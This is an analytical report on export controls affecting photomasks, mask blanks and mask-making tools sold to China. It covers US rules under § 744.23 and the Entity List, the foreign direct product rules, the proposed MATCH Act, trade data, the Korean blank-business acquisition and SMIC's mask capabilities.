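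### The exception for companies that make masks

Paragraph (a)(4) of § 744.23 is meant to stop American goods from helping China build its own chipmaking equipment. It requires a licence to send China any listed item for use in developing or producing the equipment, components, assemblies or accessories in several entries, including 3B001, 3B002 and 3B991. These entries also cover masks and blanks, so without an exception, a Chinese mask shop would count as an equipment maker. An American supplier would then need a licence to sell it even a low-level machine for making masks for car chips.

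The exception has narrowed since October 2023. The table shows when an American supplier needs a licence under paragraph (a)(4) to send a listed item to a Chinese company, depending on what that company will make with it.

| What the Chinese company makes | October 2023 text | February 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| DUV phase-shift masks (3B001.h) and masks for listed chips (3B001.g) | No licence | No licence |
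| Ordinary masks and DUV blanks (3B991.b.2.a and b) | No licence | No licence |
| EUV blanks (3B001.j) | No licence | Licence |
| EUV masks now in 3B001.q | No licence under their former entries | Licence |
| Low-level mask inspection and repair tools (rest of 3B991.b.2) | No licence | Licence |
| Listed mask writers (3B001.f.3) | Licence | Licence |

Most EUV masks lost the exception when BIS moved them from 3B991 to 3B001.q, which the exception doesn't mention.

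For DUV masks, the exception lets an American company sell a Chinese mask shop a 3B991 inspection tool to check its phase-shift masks, or sell a Chinese blank maker a listed measuring tool, without a licence under paragraph (a)(4). The company does need a licence if the customer will use the same machine to develop EUV masks, or if a Chinese toolmaker wants the machine as a model for its own inspection tool. The 2023 text would have allowed the sale to the toolmaker without a licence.

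The same exceptions apply when the goods go through a third country. If an American part goes into a laser in Malaysia, and a Chinese toolmaker uses that laser to build a mask writer, the part can need a licence. But if the laser is for making DUV masks, paragraph (a)(4) doesn't apply.

This paragraph has not covered unlisted goods since October 2023, so an American supplier can send ordinary screws, tubing or standard sputtering targets to a Chinese equipment maker unless another rule applies. A mask shop that is part of an advanced chip factory can't rely on the exception, which doesn't affect paragraph (a)(2).

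BIS's later rule of 19 November 2026 mainly concerns remote access to AI chips and checks on companies that design and make advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new § 744.24 but no change to the mask exception.

### The Entity List and the 50% rule

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the Entity List since December 2020 and has its own mask shop. An American supplier therefore needs a licence to send that shop a DUV blank or an ordinary spare part, whatever chips the masks are for.

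SMIC's listing doesn't extend to an independent mask shop that sells to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the companies it added in December 2024 as having a role in advanced chips or making chipmaking equipment. It didn't put mask makers in a separate category, so an exporter has to check each mask shop by name and address, along with its parent.

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations. It suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce.

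Until the suspension ends, a listed chipmaker could put its mask shop in a subsidiary with a different name, and the subsidiary wouldn't automatically need a licence. But selling to that subsidiary would be risky for an American supplier. The December 2024 guidance tells exporters to investigate new customers whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed company, especially if the customers want the same goods the listed company used to buy. It gives a similar warning about a new customer who wants a product the supplier customised for a company now on the list.

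License Exception Restricted Fabrication Facility lets suppliers ship some goods to certain listed factories that don't currently make advanced-node chips. It excludes goods in 3B001 and 3B002, but a DUV blank or inspection tool in 3B991 could qualify if the exporter notifies BIS 45 days ahead and reports on its use. Only one factory was eligible when the exception began.

### When foreign-made goods need an American licence

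A foreign product can come under US jurisdiction if its maker used certain American technology, software or plant equipment. Under the two December 2024 rules, it is also enough for the product to contain a part from a plant with such equipment.

The test for parts covers most machines. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it tells exporters to presume any chip comes from a plant that meets the test. A mask writer or mask inspection machine contains many chips, so its maker would have to prove that none of them came from such a plant.

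A mask blank contains no chips, so the supplier has to check the equipment in the plant that made it to determine whether it falls under US jurisdiction. Veeco's ion-beam machines are probably a major enough part of an EUV blank plant to bring its output under that jurisdiction. A DUV blank may come from a plant with much less American equipment.

The first rule, the semiconductor manufacturing equipment foreign direct product (SME FDP) rule, applies to items going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. The second, the footnote 5 rule, applies when companies with a footnote 5 designation on the Entity List are involved.

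| Mask item | SME FDP rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that coat EUV mirrors; EUV pellicles and equipment for making them; EUV mask and blank inspectors | Covered | Not covered |
| EUV blanks, EUV masks in 3B001.q and listed mask writers | Not covered | Covered |
| DUV mask inspectors and repair tools in 3B991 or 3B992 | Not covered | Covered |
| DUV blanks, DUV phase-shift masks and ordinary masks | Not covered | Not covered |

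Some exports covered by the SME FDP rule don't need an American licence. The rule exempts exports from a set of allied countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Austria, as long as the exporter isn't Chinese-owned. It also exempts exports from other countries if the government has equivalent controls. BIS justified the exemptions by saying that these governments belong to groups such as Wassenaar and can control the equipment themselves.

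The footnote 5 rule has similar limits. It requires no American licence for any of the goods in the table when a company that isn't Chinese-owned exports them from Japan or Austria. Lasertec can therefore sell a DUV mask inspector from Japan to a footnote 5 factory without an American licence, while KLA needs one to sell the equivalent machine from the United States.

South Korea wasn't on the allied list in December 2024. A South Korean maker of EUV pellicles could therefore need an American licence to sell them to China if its plant relies on American technology and BIS hasn't recognised equivalent South Korean controls.

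Singapore has no exemption either, which could matter for HOYA's EUV blanks. If HOYA's Singapore unit sold them to a footnote 5 company, it would need an American licence if officials went by the unit's own headquarters in Singapore, but not if they went by its parent's in Japan.

An older rule for Huawei and its affiliates (footnote 1) is broader because it isn't limited to a list of chipmaking products and has no exemption for allies. A Japanese supplier could need an American licence for a DUV blank if it knows that a mask made from it is for a Huawei chip and the supplier's plant uses enough American equipment. Mask shops usually know whose design they are writing, but a blank supplier may not.

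### American citizens and servicing

The United States also restricts what its own companies, citizens and residents ("US persons") do for Chinese chipmakers, even if the product is entirely foreign. They can need a licence to ship such goods to an advanced chip factory, arrange their shipment or service them there. For certain advanced equipment, including EUV mask inspection tools, they can need one to ship to China or arrange a sale there, whatever the buyer makes.

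BIS later relaxed this restriction for individuals. An American engineer who works for Lasertec or NuFlare generally doesn't need a personal licence, because those companies are headquartered in an allied country. According to BIS guidance, the exemption was meant to stop such companies from discriminating against American staff. The exemption doesn't cover American companies, so KLA can't use it by sending an employee.

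Servicing a machine can also involve exporting parts or information. An American company can need a licence to send a repair manual to an advanced chip factory, even if the manual is unlisted. An upgrade can count as developing equipment under paragraph (a)(4), but BIS doesn't regard fitting an unlisted spare part to a finished machine as producing it.

Exporters also have to consider a machine's history before they repair it. The December 2024 guidance warns against servicing a machine if it isn't clear that the original export had the necessary licence, or if someone has since altered the machine for more advanced work. A Chinese mask shop could therefore buy a used writer through a dealer and find that no foreign supplier is willing to service it.

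### Catch-all rules in Japan and Europe

Japan and the European Union also have catch-all rules, but these focus on weapons. In Japan, an unlisted product can need a licence if it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in some cases, conventional weapons. METI can also tell an exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence. It tightened the rules on conventional weapons in October 2025.

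The EU rule also covers uses in weapons of mass destruction and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. EU leaders declared an embargo on arms sales to China in 1989, but member states have disagreed on whether that political declaration counts as an arms embargo under this rule. A member state can also control unlisted goods on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did when it created its national list.

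Neither system has a direct equivalent of the American rule on advanced chip factories. One commenter on the US Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rules said that no ally had told its citizens that helping China make advanced chips could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. A Japanese supplier that sells DUV blanks for phone processors may therefore have no reason to apply for a licence, even if it knows the processors are very advanced.

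To service machines abroad, European and Japanese suppliers need licences for listed spare parts, software and know-how. The EU also controls technical assistance for listed goods, but mainly when it is for weapons or military use. An engineer who visits a Chinese mask shop to realign a lawfully exported mask writer may therefore need no new licence, unless the original licence had conditions on servicing. This gives Austria and Japan a reason to attach such conditions when they first approve a machine's export.

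### Four shipments to China

In the cases below, the buyer is an independent Chinese mask shop that isn't on the Entity List. It makes DUV masks for several factories and has no military or Huawei orders. Only the first case involves EUV work.

| Shipment | Licence from the exporting country | Extra American licence |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese EUV blank | Yes | No |
| Japanese DUV phase-shift blank | Usually no | No |
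| American DUV mask inspector | Usually no, but depends on the end use | Not applicable |
| Austrian multi-beam writer | Yes | Usually no |

The Japanese EUV blank is a listed item, so the supplier has to apply to METI for a licence. METI would probably ask why a shop with no commercial EUV customer wanted it. The most likely answer is research, and METI could then grant or refuse the licence. Because the blank comes from Japan, the American rules for foreign-made goods wouldn't require a second licence even if the buyer had a footnote 5 designation, so the United States would have little legal power to stop a sale that METI had approved.

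The Japanese DUV phase-shift blank needs no licence under Japan's list, and neither of the December 2024 rules covers it. The supplier could ship the blank even if it expected the finished masks to go to a factory making 7 nm chips, unless Japan's weapons-related rules applied. An American company shipping the same blank would have to consider whether it was really destined for that factory.

Whether the American inspection tool needs a licence depends most on the buyer. The mask shop makes DUV masks, so paragraph (a)(4) doesn't require a licence. If the shop isn't part of an advanced chip factory, paragraph (a)(2) probably doesn't either. The answer changes if the shop starts EUV work, moves into a building connected to an advanced factory, or belongs to a company on the Entity List. An American supplier therefore needs to ask about ownership, customers and premises, while a Japanese competitor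 may only need to rule out military use.

The Austrian mask writer is on the EU control list, so IMS has to apply to the Austrian authorities for a licence. Because the machine contains chips, it could come under US jurisdiction if the buyer had a footnote 5 designation, but exports from Austria are exempt, so IMS doesn't need an American licence. IMS is also linked to the United States through Intel, which bought the company in 2015 and kept a majority when it sold minority stakes in 2023. If the machine were for an advanced chip factory, Intel could need a US licence to take part in approving the sale, although IMS, as an Austrian company, isn't a US person.

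### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would use American jurisdiction to push allies towards the same restrictions. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), proposed on 16 June 2026, would add a version of the act to the House of Representatives' annual defence bill.

Baumgartner's version requires government agencies to identify "key chokepoint" equipment within 90 days, meaning equipment or components that China and other countries of concern don't make in high volume with comparable capabilities. The list must include all "semiconductor manufacturing equipment or components" in 3B001 and 3B002 as of 1 January 2026, along with certain DUV scanners.

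The United States would then ask its allies to refuse most sales of this equipment to China and to require licences for servicing it. If they had not done so within 240 days, the United States would have to extend its own controls to their exports, using American parts or technology in the products as the legal basis. The government could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. It could lift the controls for an ally that later adopted matching ones. The section would expire after five years.

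Servicing includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. Most existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt from the countrywide controls. This could help Photronics, which has two factories there, compete with Chinese mask shops that couldn't buy the same tools.

### Would the Act cover masks and blanks?

The Act would cover listed mask writers and EUV mask inspectors, because they are clearly equipment. Its coverage of masks and blanks is less certain, because the amendment doesn't define "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" and most people wouldn't call a glass plate equipment.

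The structure of the American list suggests that it covers them. The heading of 3B001 describes manufacturing equipment, and the entry lists masks and EUV blanks. Paragraph (a)(4) of § 744.23 also refers to equipment and components "specified in" 3B001, then makes an exception for certain masks. That exception would be unnecessary if masks weren't equipment or components. A company could answer that BIS added the exception only to prevent confusion, or that a mask is an accessory, a word the Act leaves out.

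If masks and blanks do count, Japan would come under pressure to refuse nearly all sales to Chinese buyers of EUV blanks and of DUV phase-shift masks for logic chips. The United States would also have to replace its own policy for these goods, which generally favours civilian buyers, with a presumption of denial.

DUV blanks, DUV mask inspectors, most repair tools and DUV pellicles are not in 3B001 or 3B002, so they would stay outside the minimum list. Agencies could add the inspectors and repair tools if they found that China had no comparable product in high volume.

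The Act could still stop these goods from reaching particular buyers. It would bar nearly all products with an American connection from "key" facilities, including SMIC's and those of any Chinese maker of semiconductor manufacturing equipment. If a mask counts as equipment, every Chinese mask shop could count as an equipment maker. A Japanese supplier might then need permission to sell such a shop even a basic DUV blank, if the plant that made the blank used American technology. Baumgartner's amendment contains nothing like the mask exception in paragraph (a)(4), and it isn't clear that Congress intends this result. Adding a sentence that defines equipment or preserves the exception would settle whether mask shops are covered.

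### Where the bill stands

The proposal moved into negotiations over the defence bill during 2026. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The MATCH Act has a separate Senate bill, S. 4281, but Senator Tim Scott's support was important because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report on 3 December that Scott had backed a group of chip bills for the first time.

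Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott had been the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills. As of 5 December 2026, the Act isn't law. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

The version now under negotiation gives allies 150 days, instead of the 240 in Baumgartner's. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the deadline would be 30 May 2027 instead of 28 August. Faisal also reported that negotiators had replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines with a licence requirement. Baumgartner's June text already required a licence, but with a presumption of denial, so the practical difference depends on how officials would review applications under the final text.

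### The arguments for and against

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that restrictions on American companies achieve little if Chinese factories can buy similar machines from allied countries. Senator Pete Ricketts, a leading sponsor, says keeping advanced equipment from China is necessary to slow the growth of its chip industry, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The Act's text also stresses fairness to American companies, which lose sales when foreign competitors face looser rules.

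This argument partly applies to mask-making equipment. KLA may need a licence to sell a DUV inspector to an advanced factory when Lasertec doesn't, and Japan could let NuFlare sell a multi-beam writer after Austria refused IMS a licence. A common rule would reduce both problems. But Austria and Japan already require licences for multi-beam writers. If they refuse most sales to China, the Act would have little effect on sales of these machines.

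European governments object mainly to how the United States would impose the rules. 葉 quotes Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, as insisting that allies agree on export controls through consultation. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reported in November that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable". The bill begins with diplomacy and lets allies use their own laws, as supporters can point out, but an ally that disagreed with the policy would still face American controls after the deadline.

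The MATCH Act could put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. Both figures concern scanners, and there is no comparable estimate for mask suppliers. The effect on a blank maker could be small if the Act covers only EUV blanks, or severe if it also stops DUV blanks from reaching Chinese mask shops.

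China has criticised the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). Suppliers could respond to the Act by trying to remove American technology from their products to escape US jurisdiction. This would be difficult for a mask writer, which contains many chips, but perhaps easier for a DUV blank.

A ban could also give Chinese toolmakers customers that would otherwise buy foreign machines. The "chokepoint" test partly addresses this objection by directing new controls towards products that China can't yet make well in volume. But the test doesn't apply to the minimum list, so if a Chinese company began making good multi-beam writers in volume, the Act would still require the United States to press Austria and Japan to refuse sales of their own.

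## What China still buys from foreign suppliers

Chinese companies can still get much mask-making capability from foreign suppliers without breaking export rules. They can import unlisted goods, such as DUV blanks and DUV inspection tools, and apply for licences for listed ones. They can order masks from foreign-owned shops inside China. They can also buy a foreign supplier, as a Chinese solar-materials company did in March 2026 when it took over a South Korean maker of DUV blanks. Imports are the hardest of these to measure because customs codes group mask goods with other goods traded in much larger amounts.

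### What the customs codes mix together

Customs offices around the world share a set of six-digit product codes. None of the codes that matter here covers mask goods alone.

| Goods | Six-digit code | What else the code includes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask writers and mask repair tools | 8486.40 | Machines that package finished chips; robots that load and move wafers |
| Optical mask inspection tools | 9031.41 | Optical tools that inspect wafers and chips |
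| Blanks already coated with resist | Usually 3701.99 | Other unexposed photographic plates |

The second code, 9031.41, is the most misleading. A chip factory needs far more tools to inspect wafers than a mask shop needs to inspect masks, so a rise in Chinese imports under this code mostly reflects new chip factories. The code also leaves out electron-beam mask inspection tools, because it covers only optical instruments.

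Countries can divide a six-digit tariff code further. Indonesia has a separate line for focused ion beam machines that make or repair masks. China's line 8486.40.10 covers all machines that make or repair masks, so it is a much better guide to mask writers than the six-digit total. But it still combines multi-beam writers with old laser writers used to make masks for car chips.

### What the equipment totals show

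TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) reports, citing Chinese customs data, that China imported $47.1 billion of chipmaking equipment of all kinds in 2024. Japan was the largest supplier, with $14.3 billion, or about 30%. Imports from Japan in the first half of 2025 came to $6.4 billion, 2.9% less than a year earlier.

China bought 96.7 billion yen ($696 million) of chipmaking equipment from Japan in April 2023, after METI had published its draft rule but before Japan's controls took effect. Chen reported the figure for the Chinese chip-news service JW Insights, using Japanese customs data. Purchases averaged about $1.2 billion a month in 2024 and $1.1 billion a month in the first half of 2025.

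A single month is a limited baseline, and April 2023 may have been weak, since the number of machines was 38.5% lower than a year earlier. Japanese and Chinese customs may also count slightly different goods. Still, these figures show no sign that the July 2023 controls reduced Japan's total equipment sales to China.

These import figures show almost nothing about masks, though. If a multi-beam writer costs $50 million (an assumed round figure), buying four fewer would account for the whole fall of about $190 million in the first half of 2025, and buying ten more in 2024 would have added only 3.5% to that year's imports from Japan. Machine counts don't help either, because the 3,334 machines in Chen's figures had an average price of about $209,000, which means most were small equipment.

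The 2023 controls on mask goods are also unlikely to show up in trade data, because China had no commercial EUV scanners and so was already buying few EUV mask goods.

Suppliers' accounts also have to be read with care. KLA sells far more tools for wafers than for masks, so the Chinese share of its sales mainly reflects demand from chip factories. HOYA's sales also include spectacle lenses and glass for hard disks. Lasertec is closer to a pure mask business, but its Chinese share can fall simply because customers in Taiwan or South Korea buy more EUV inspection tools. Photronics reports that operations outside the United States brought in 86% of its revenue in fiscal 2023 and 82% in fiscal 2025. Those figures combine China with Taiwan, South Korea and Europe, so the decline may have nothing to do with China.

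### Which mask goods are worth stockpiling

Less than four months passed between METI's 2023 draft and the start of the controls. Some tools took a year or more to arrive, so a Chinese mask shop that ordered one after seeing the draft would probably not have received it before the controls began. It could have bought EUV blanks in time, but without an EUV scanner it could use them only for research.

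DUV blanks are much better suited to stockpiling. A 6-inch quartz plate weighs about a third of a kilogram and keeps for years, although the resist on it doesn't. A shop could store blanks without resist and coat them as needed, if it had the coating equipment and could match the blank maker's quality.

A stock of blanks would also last longer than a stock of most chipmaking materials, because a factory can print the same chip for a long time with one set of masks, replacing those that wear out or become contaminated. Photronics tells investors that demand for masks depends mainly on how many new chips companies design, not on how many they sell.

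The size of a useful stockpile depends on how many masks each chip design needs. 中财网's *空白掩膜版国产替代加速* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a broker's research, gives about 30 layers for a 130 nm chip, 50 for 28 nm and 60 for 14 or 10 nm. At one mask per layer, 6,000 blanks would be enough for 100 chip designs of the 14 nm generation, before allowing for spoiled plates and replacements. They would weigh about two tonnes without packaging. Chinese buyers could therefore store several years' supply for their most important chips while a government held a long public consultation on controlling DUV blanks.

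The MATCH Act would create such a delay. The latest version gives allies 150 days, which would be enough time to ship blanks, pellicles and spare parts, but usually not to order and receive a new mask writer. A mask shop with machines already on order would gain the most from speeding up delivery.

### Foreign-owned mask shops inside China

A Chinese chip factory can also buy from a foreign mask maker without importing a mask. Photronics opened two plants in China in 2019. The Xiamen plant, a joint venture with Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) of Japan, makes masks for chips, and the Hefei plant makes masks for displays. Tekscend has a plant in Shanghai, which it inherited from Toppan. Masks from these plants don't appear in China's import statistics, though the blanks and machines they import do.

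DNP and Photronics compete in most of the world but are partners in China and Taiwan, so Chinese customers deal with two of the three main merchant mask makers as a single supplier.

Photronics classes chip masks for 28 nm and smaller as "high-end", but this sales category doesn't establish how fine a pattern the Xiamen plant can make. American rules give the plant a strong reason to stay above the 16/14 nm generation, where logic chips become "advanced-node". Making masks for 28 nm or 22 nm chips, for buyers that aren't on the Entity List, carries much less legal risk. The plant could be able to make finer masks, since those for the earlier advanced nodes need much the same DUV equipment.

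Export rules also limit what Photronics can bring to Xiamen. The company has bought a multi-beam writer, but because such writers are listed, moving it to China or buying another for Xiamen would need a licence. Photronics develops its chip masks mainly in Boise, Idaho, where it is now working on masks for 7 nm and below, including EUV masks. Sending a recipe for listed phase-shift masks from Boise to Xiamen also needs a licence, even within the company. DUV inspection and repair tools are usually easier to bring in.

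Export rules can also limit who the plant can sell to. Photronics warns that US regulations could bar its foreign sites from making or delivering masks to certain restricted organisations if the masks are based on American technology or contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content. A mask made in Xiamen for a nearby factory may therefore need an American licence even though it never leaves China.

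The company's list of risks gives some idea of how much such a shop still depends on other countries. The company buys its quartz blanks mainly from Japanese and South Korean suppliers, without long-term contracts, and relies on a few equipment makers for new machines and repairs. It lists government restrictions as one possible cause of late deliveries or missed servicing.

These plants help China by supplying its factories quickly with masks from an experienced maker and by teaching local engineers the work. But the owners have much to lose from breaking American or Japanese rules, and they keep records of which designs they have written. Foreign officials would have less influence over a Chinese-owned shop with the same machines. Photronics lists expropriation by the Chinese government among its risks. A seizure would give China the machines and trained staff, but would probably end the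 foreign servicing that keeps the machines accurate.

### The sale of SK Enpulse's blank business

In September 2025, Fusion New Material, a Changzhou company that mainly makes conductive paste for solar cells, agreed to buy the mask-blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse. *China's Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material* (Tang, 2025) gives the price as 68 billion won, about $49 million. Fusion brought in an investment firm as a partner and planned to own at least 95%.

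The business makes blanks for 193 nm DUV lithography and for older 248 nm scanners. Tang reported that China depended almost entirely on Japan for high-end 193 nm blanks. The business had revenue of only 4.3 million yuan ($603,500) in 2024 and an operating loss of 5.1 million yuan.

The deal closed on 31 March 2026. *Aggregate Materials* (2026), a machine-translated news item, puts the amount paid at 298 million yuan, less than the agreed price. Fusion now holds 96.88% of a Chinese company whose subsidiary owns all of the business, which has been renamed Lumina Mask. The transfer of 29 US patent applications was still under way.

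#### Why SK sold it

The South Korean group SKC, SK Enpulse's parent, had gone into blanks to compete with Japanese suppliers. Asia Economy's *SKC Accelerates High-End Domestic Production of Semiconductor Process Core Material 'Blank Mask'* reported at the time that two Japanese companies held about 95% of the world market and over 99% of its high end. By 2025 SKC wanted money for chip packaging and glass substrates, and to pay off debt. It described the sale as part of a reorganisation of its chip materials business that began in 2023, in which it also sold its ceramics, wet chemicals and polishing pads businesses.

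Fusion paid little for the Korean business compared with the cost of building one from scratch. The acquisition gave it a working plant, tested products and engineers who had already spent years on the problem. Its planned factory in Shanghai will cost 1.1 billion yuan, nearly four times the price of the acquisition.

#### Why export lists did not decide the matter

Export lists cover goods, software and technology that cross a border. When Fusion took over Lumina, only the shares changed hands and the plant stayed in South Korea, so the lists didn't cover the takeover. They also wouldn't have stopped the company from sending its know-how to China, because Wassenaar members control blank-making technology only for EUV blanks. Coating machines for DUV blanks are usually unlisted too. The patent applications posed no obstacle, since American rules don't control what a published application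 already discloses.

However, Lumina would need a South Korean licence to send any know-how about EUV blanks to Shanghai, regardless of who owned the company.

South Korea has separate laws on selling important technology abroad, which can apply to the sale of a company. A draft listing document for another company, published by the Hong Kong exchange in 2026, summarises them. A seller must get the industry minister's approval or notify the minister beforehand if the technology is on the ministry's list of "national core technology" or its list of "national advanced strategic technology". Selling core technology without approval can bring up to ten years in prison, and selling strategic technology without approval can bring up to fifteen. The laws require no approval for other technology.

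Public accounts of the deal don't show which case applied to SK Enpulse. *Aggregate Materials* reports that all the preconditions for the transfer had been met, but mentions no decision by the Korean government. Either the technology was on neither list or the parties had satisfied the ministry. The first seems more likely, since the business was small and still catching up with Japan.

The government could probably have intervened. In 2021 it designated a display-chip technology as core while the company that owned it, MagnaChip, was being sold to Chinese investors. The designation put the sale under review, Kwon reported in *'OLED Driving Chip' Designated as National Core Technology*. The buyers gave up that December, after American regulators had also objected. The SK Enpulse deal took more than six months from agreement to completion, long enough for a similar step. An amendment due to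 take effect in July 2025 had also given the minister a new power to tell companies to submit their technology for assessment.

#### What the purchase gives China

Fusion plans to get customers used to the Korean blanks first and then supply them from China. In June 2026 it told investors that its blanks had passed production tests at the South Korean memory maker SK hynix, Taiwan Mask Corporation and two mask makers in mainland China, and that it was selling them in volume. 金融界's *聚和材料：空白掩膜版产品已通过SK海力士等国内外半导体客户的量产验证 并实现量产销售* (2026) reported that new Chinese customers would test the Korean product for at least six months. If the product passed, they could switch quickly to the Chinese version.

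A supplier can pass a customer's test long before it supplies most of that customer's blanks. 中财网's *聚和材料SKE收购落地 掩膜光伏双引擎全速增长* (2026) puts the capacity of Lumina's plant at about 10,000 blanks a year. If the plant had sold that many in 2024, revenue would have been only 430 yuan per blank, which is implausibly low for an advanced one, so it must have been running far below capacity. The same summary puts the whole Chinese market for blanks at 2.9 billion yuan in 2024, about 670 times the Korean unit's revenue that year.

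The forecasts for Shanghai vary. In July 2026 the summary gave a planned capacity of 40,000 blanks a year, with the first equipment on order and production starting in the second half of 2027. By the end of October, 中财网 was citing 20,000 blanks a year in China, though this figure may cover only part of the plan. The main customer tests, first due to finish at the end of 2026, were later forecast to finish then or in 2027. These figures come from brokers recommending a share, so the delays are more believable than the sales forecasts. Fusion itself was more cautious. In an August notice reported by 第一财经's *聚和材料：SKE旗下空白掩模版业务短期内不会对公司业绩产生较大影响* (2026), it warned that expansion in China would take a long time and that the business would have little effect on its short-term results.

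If a 14 nm design needs 60 masks, the Korean plant's full output would cover about 167 mask sets a year, and the Shanghai plant's would cover 333 to 667. That would be a useful supply for a country's most important chips, if the blanks were good enough for the finest layers and the plants ran at full capacity. But in September 2026, 中财网 still put Japan's share of the world market at 83% and China's production of 193 nm blanks at almost nothing.

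The purchase matters most if new controls are introduced. If Japan listed DUV blanks tomorrow, Chinese mask shops could turn to Lumina, but only while South Korea allowed the exports. Once the Shanghai factory is in production, neither government could stop its finished blanks at a border, but they could still restrict the quartz plates, inspection tools and spare parts that it buys abroad.

### Used machines and diversion

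The foreign-owned shops are also a possible source of used equipment. If a foreign company closed a plant in China, a local buyer might offer more for the machines in place than the owner would get by shipping them home. Mask writers can usually be sold this way without an American licence. Photronics lists difficulty selling or transferring assets in China as a business risk, but an export official would be more concerned about such a sale going through.

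Diversion, in which a buyer secretly passes goods to someone the rules exclude, would be harder to detect with blanks than with machines. Blanks can change hands several times and are hard to trace once a mask shop has patterned them. A modern mask writer needs a specially prepared room, weeks of installation and regular servicing, so its supplier would normally discover that it had moved, unless the new owner could do without the supplier's help.

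Ordering masks through an intermediary may be easier than diverting either. A restricted chip designer could ask an unlisted company to place the order in its own name. Photronics had about 636 customers in fiscal 2025, and the five largest accounted for half its revenue, so the intermediary could easily be one of hundreds of small customers.

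## What Chinese mask makers can now do

China can make the DUV masks for 7 nm-class chips, since it sells such chips and foreign mask shops have strong legal reasons not to supply the masks. That ability seems to be almost entirely in SMIC's mask shop. In spring 2026, the Chinese companies that sell masks on the open market were still working towards 40 and 28 nm, mostly with imported machines. There is no good evidence that any Chinese company makes EUV masks for production, and none would have much use for them because China has no production EUV scanner.

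### What a phone chip shows about its masks

The best evidence about Chinese DUV masks comes from taking chips apart. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified the process behind Huawei's new phone processor, the Kirin 9030, as N+3, SMIC's latest version of its 7 nm-class technology. SMIC made the chip without EUV. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* then reconstructed the whole process, including the full set of masks. The firm found that N+3 is clearly denser than SMIC's previous process but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

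In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) published measurements from a second laboratory, at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They cut through the Pro version of the chip and measured its layers under an electron microscope. The first three columns below are based on their findings. The last column is derived from the patterning method and gives the spacing that the scanner, and therefore the mask, has to produce.

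| Layer | Spacing of lines on the chip | Likely method | Spacing the scanner prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | About 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 128 nm |
| Finest wires (M0) | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | 130 nm |
| Next wires up (M1) | 38 nm | Double patterning | 76 nm |
| M2 | 40 nm | Double patterning | 80 nm |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 80–82 nm |

The factory multiplies lines by printing a coarse set, coating both sides of each line and removing the original, which leaves twice as many. Repeating this gives four times as many, so the mask for the finest wires is fairly coarse. The M1 mask is harder because lines every 76 nm need a k₁ of 0.27, close to the limit of 0.25 for a single exposure.

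The masks that cut the lines to length are probably harder to make. In the finest layer the wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide and the gaps between them are about 8.5 to 11 nm. Unless the factory uses materials that etch selectively, the edge of each cut has to land in one of those gaps, which leaves a margin of about 5 nm either way. The control on mask writers sets its threshold at 17 nm, and a mask with features that far out of place would use up more than 4 nm of the margin before the scanner added any error. SMIC's best masks must be much more accurate than that, either because its writers are very accurate or because it corrects their repeatable errors.

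The Kirin 9030 is evidence of recent mask making, because nobody could write its masks until Huawei had designed the chip. However, SMIC could have bought its mask writers and blanks years ago, so the chip is not evidence of Chinese-built mask tools.

A teardown can't show how many masks the shop scrapped, how long a mask set took to make or how many chips failed. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, but they judge from the chip's structure, not from SMIC's accounts, that N+3 costs more and is harder to control. They expect that increasing density further would move M1 and M2 towards quadruple patterning, which would add masks and leave less room for alignment errors.

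### SMIC's own mask shop

Longtu Photomask (2026), a Chinese mask maker, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in May that no independent mask maker in mainland China could yet make masks for processes below 28 nm, and that only a very few leading chipmakers could. Guanshi Technology (2026), a display-parts company that moved into chip masks, told the exchange in March that SMIC makes most of its own masks for those processes. SMIC has begun buying masks for older processes from outside suppliers. Both mask makers were answering the exchange's questions about planned share sales.

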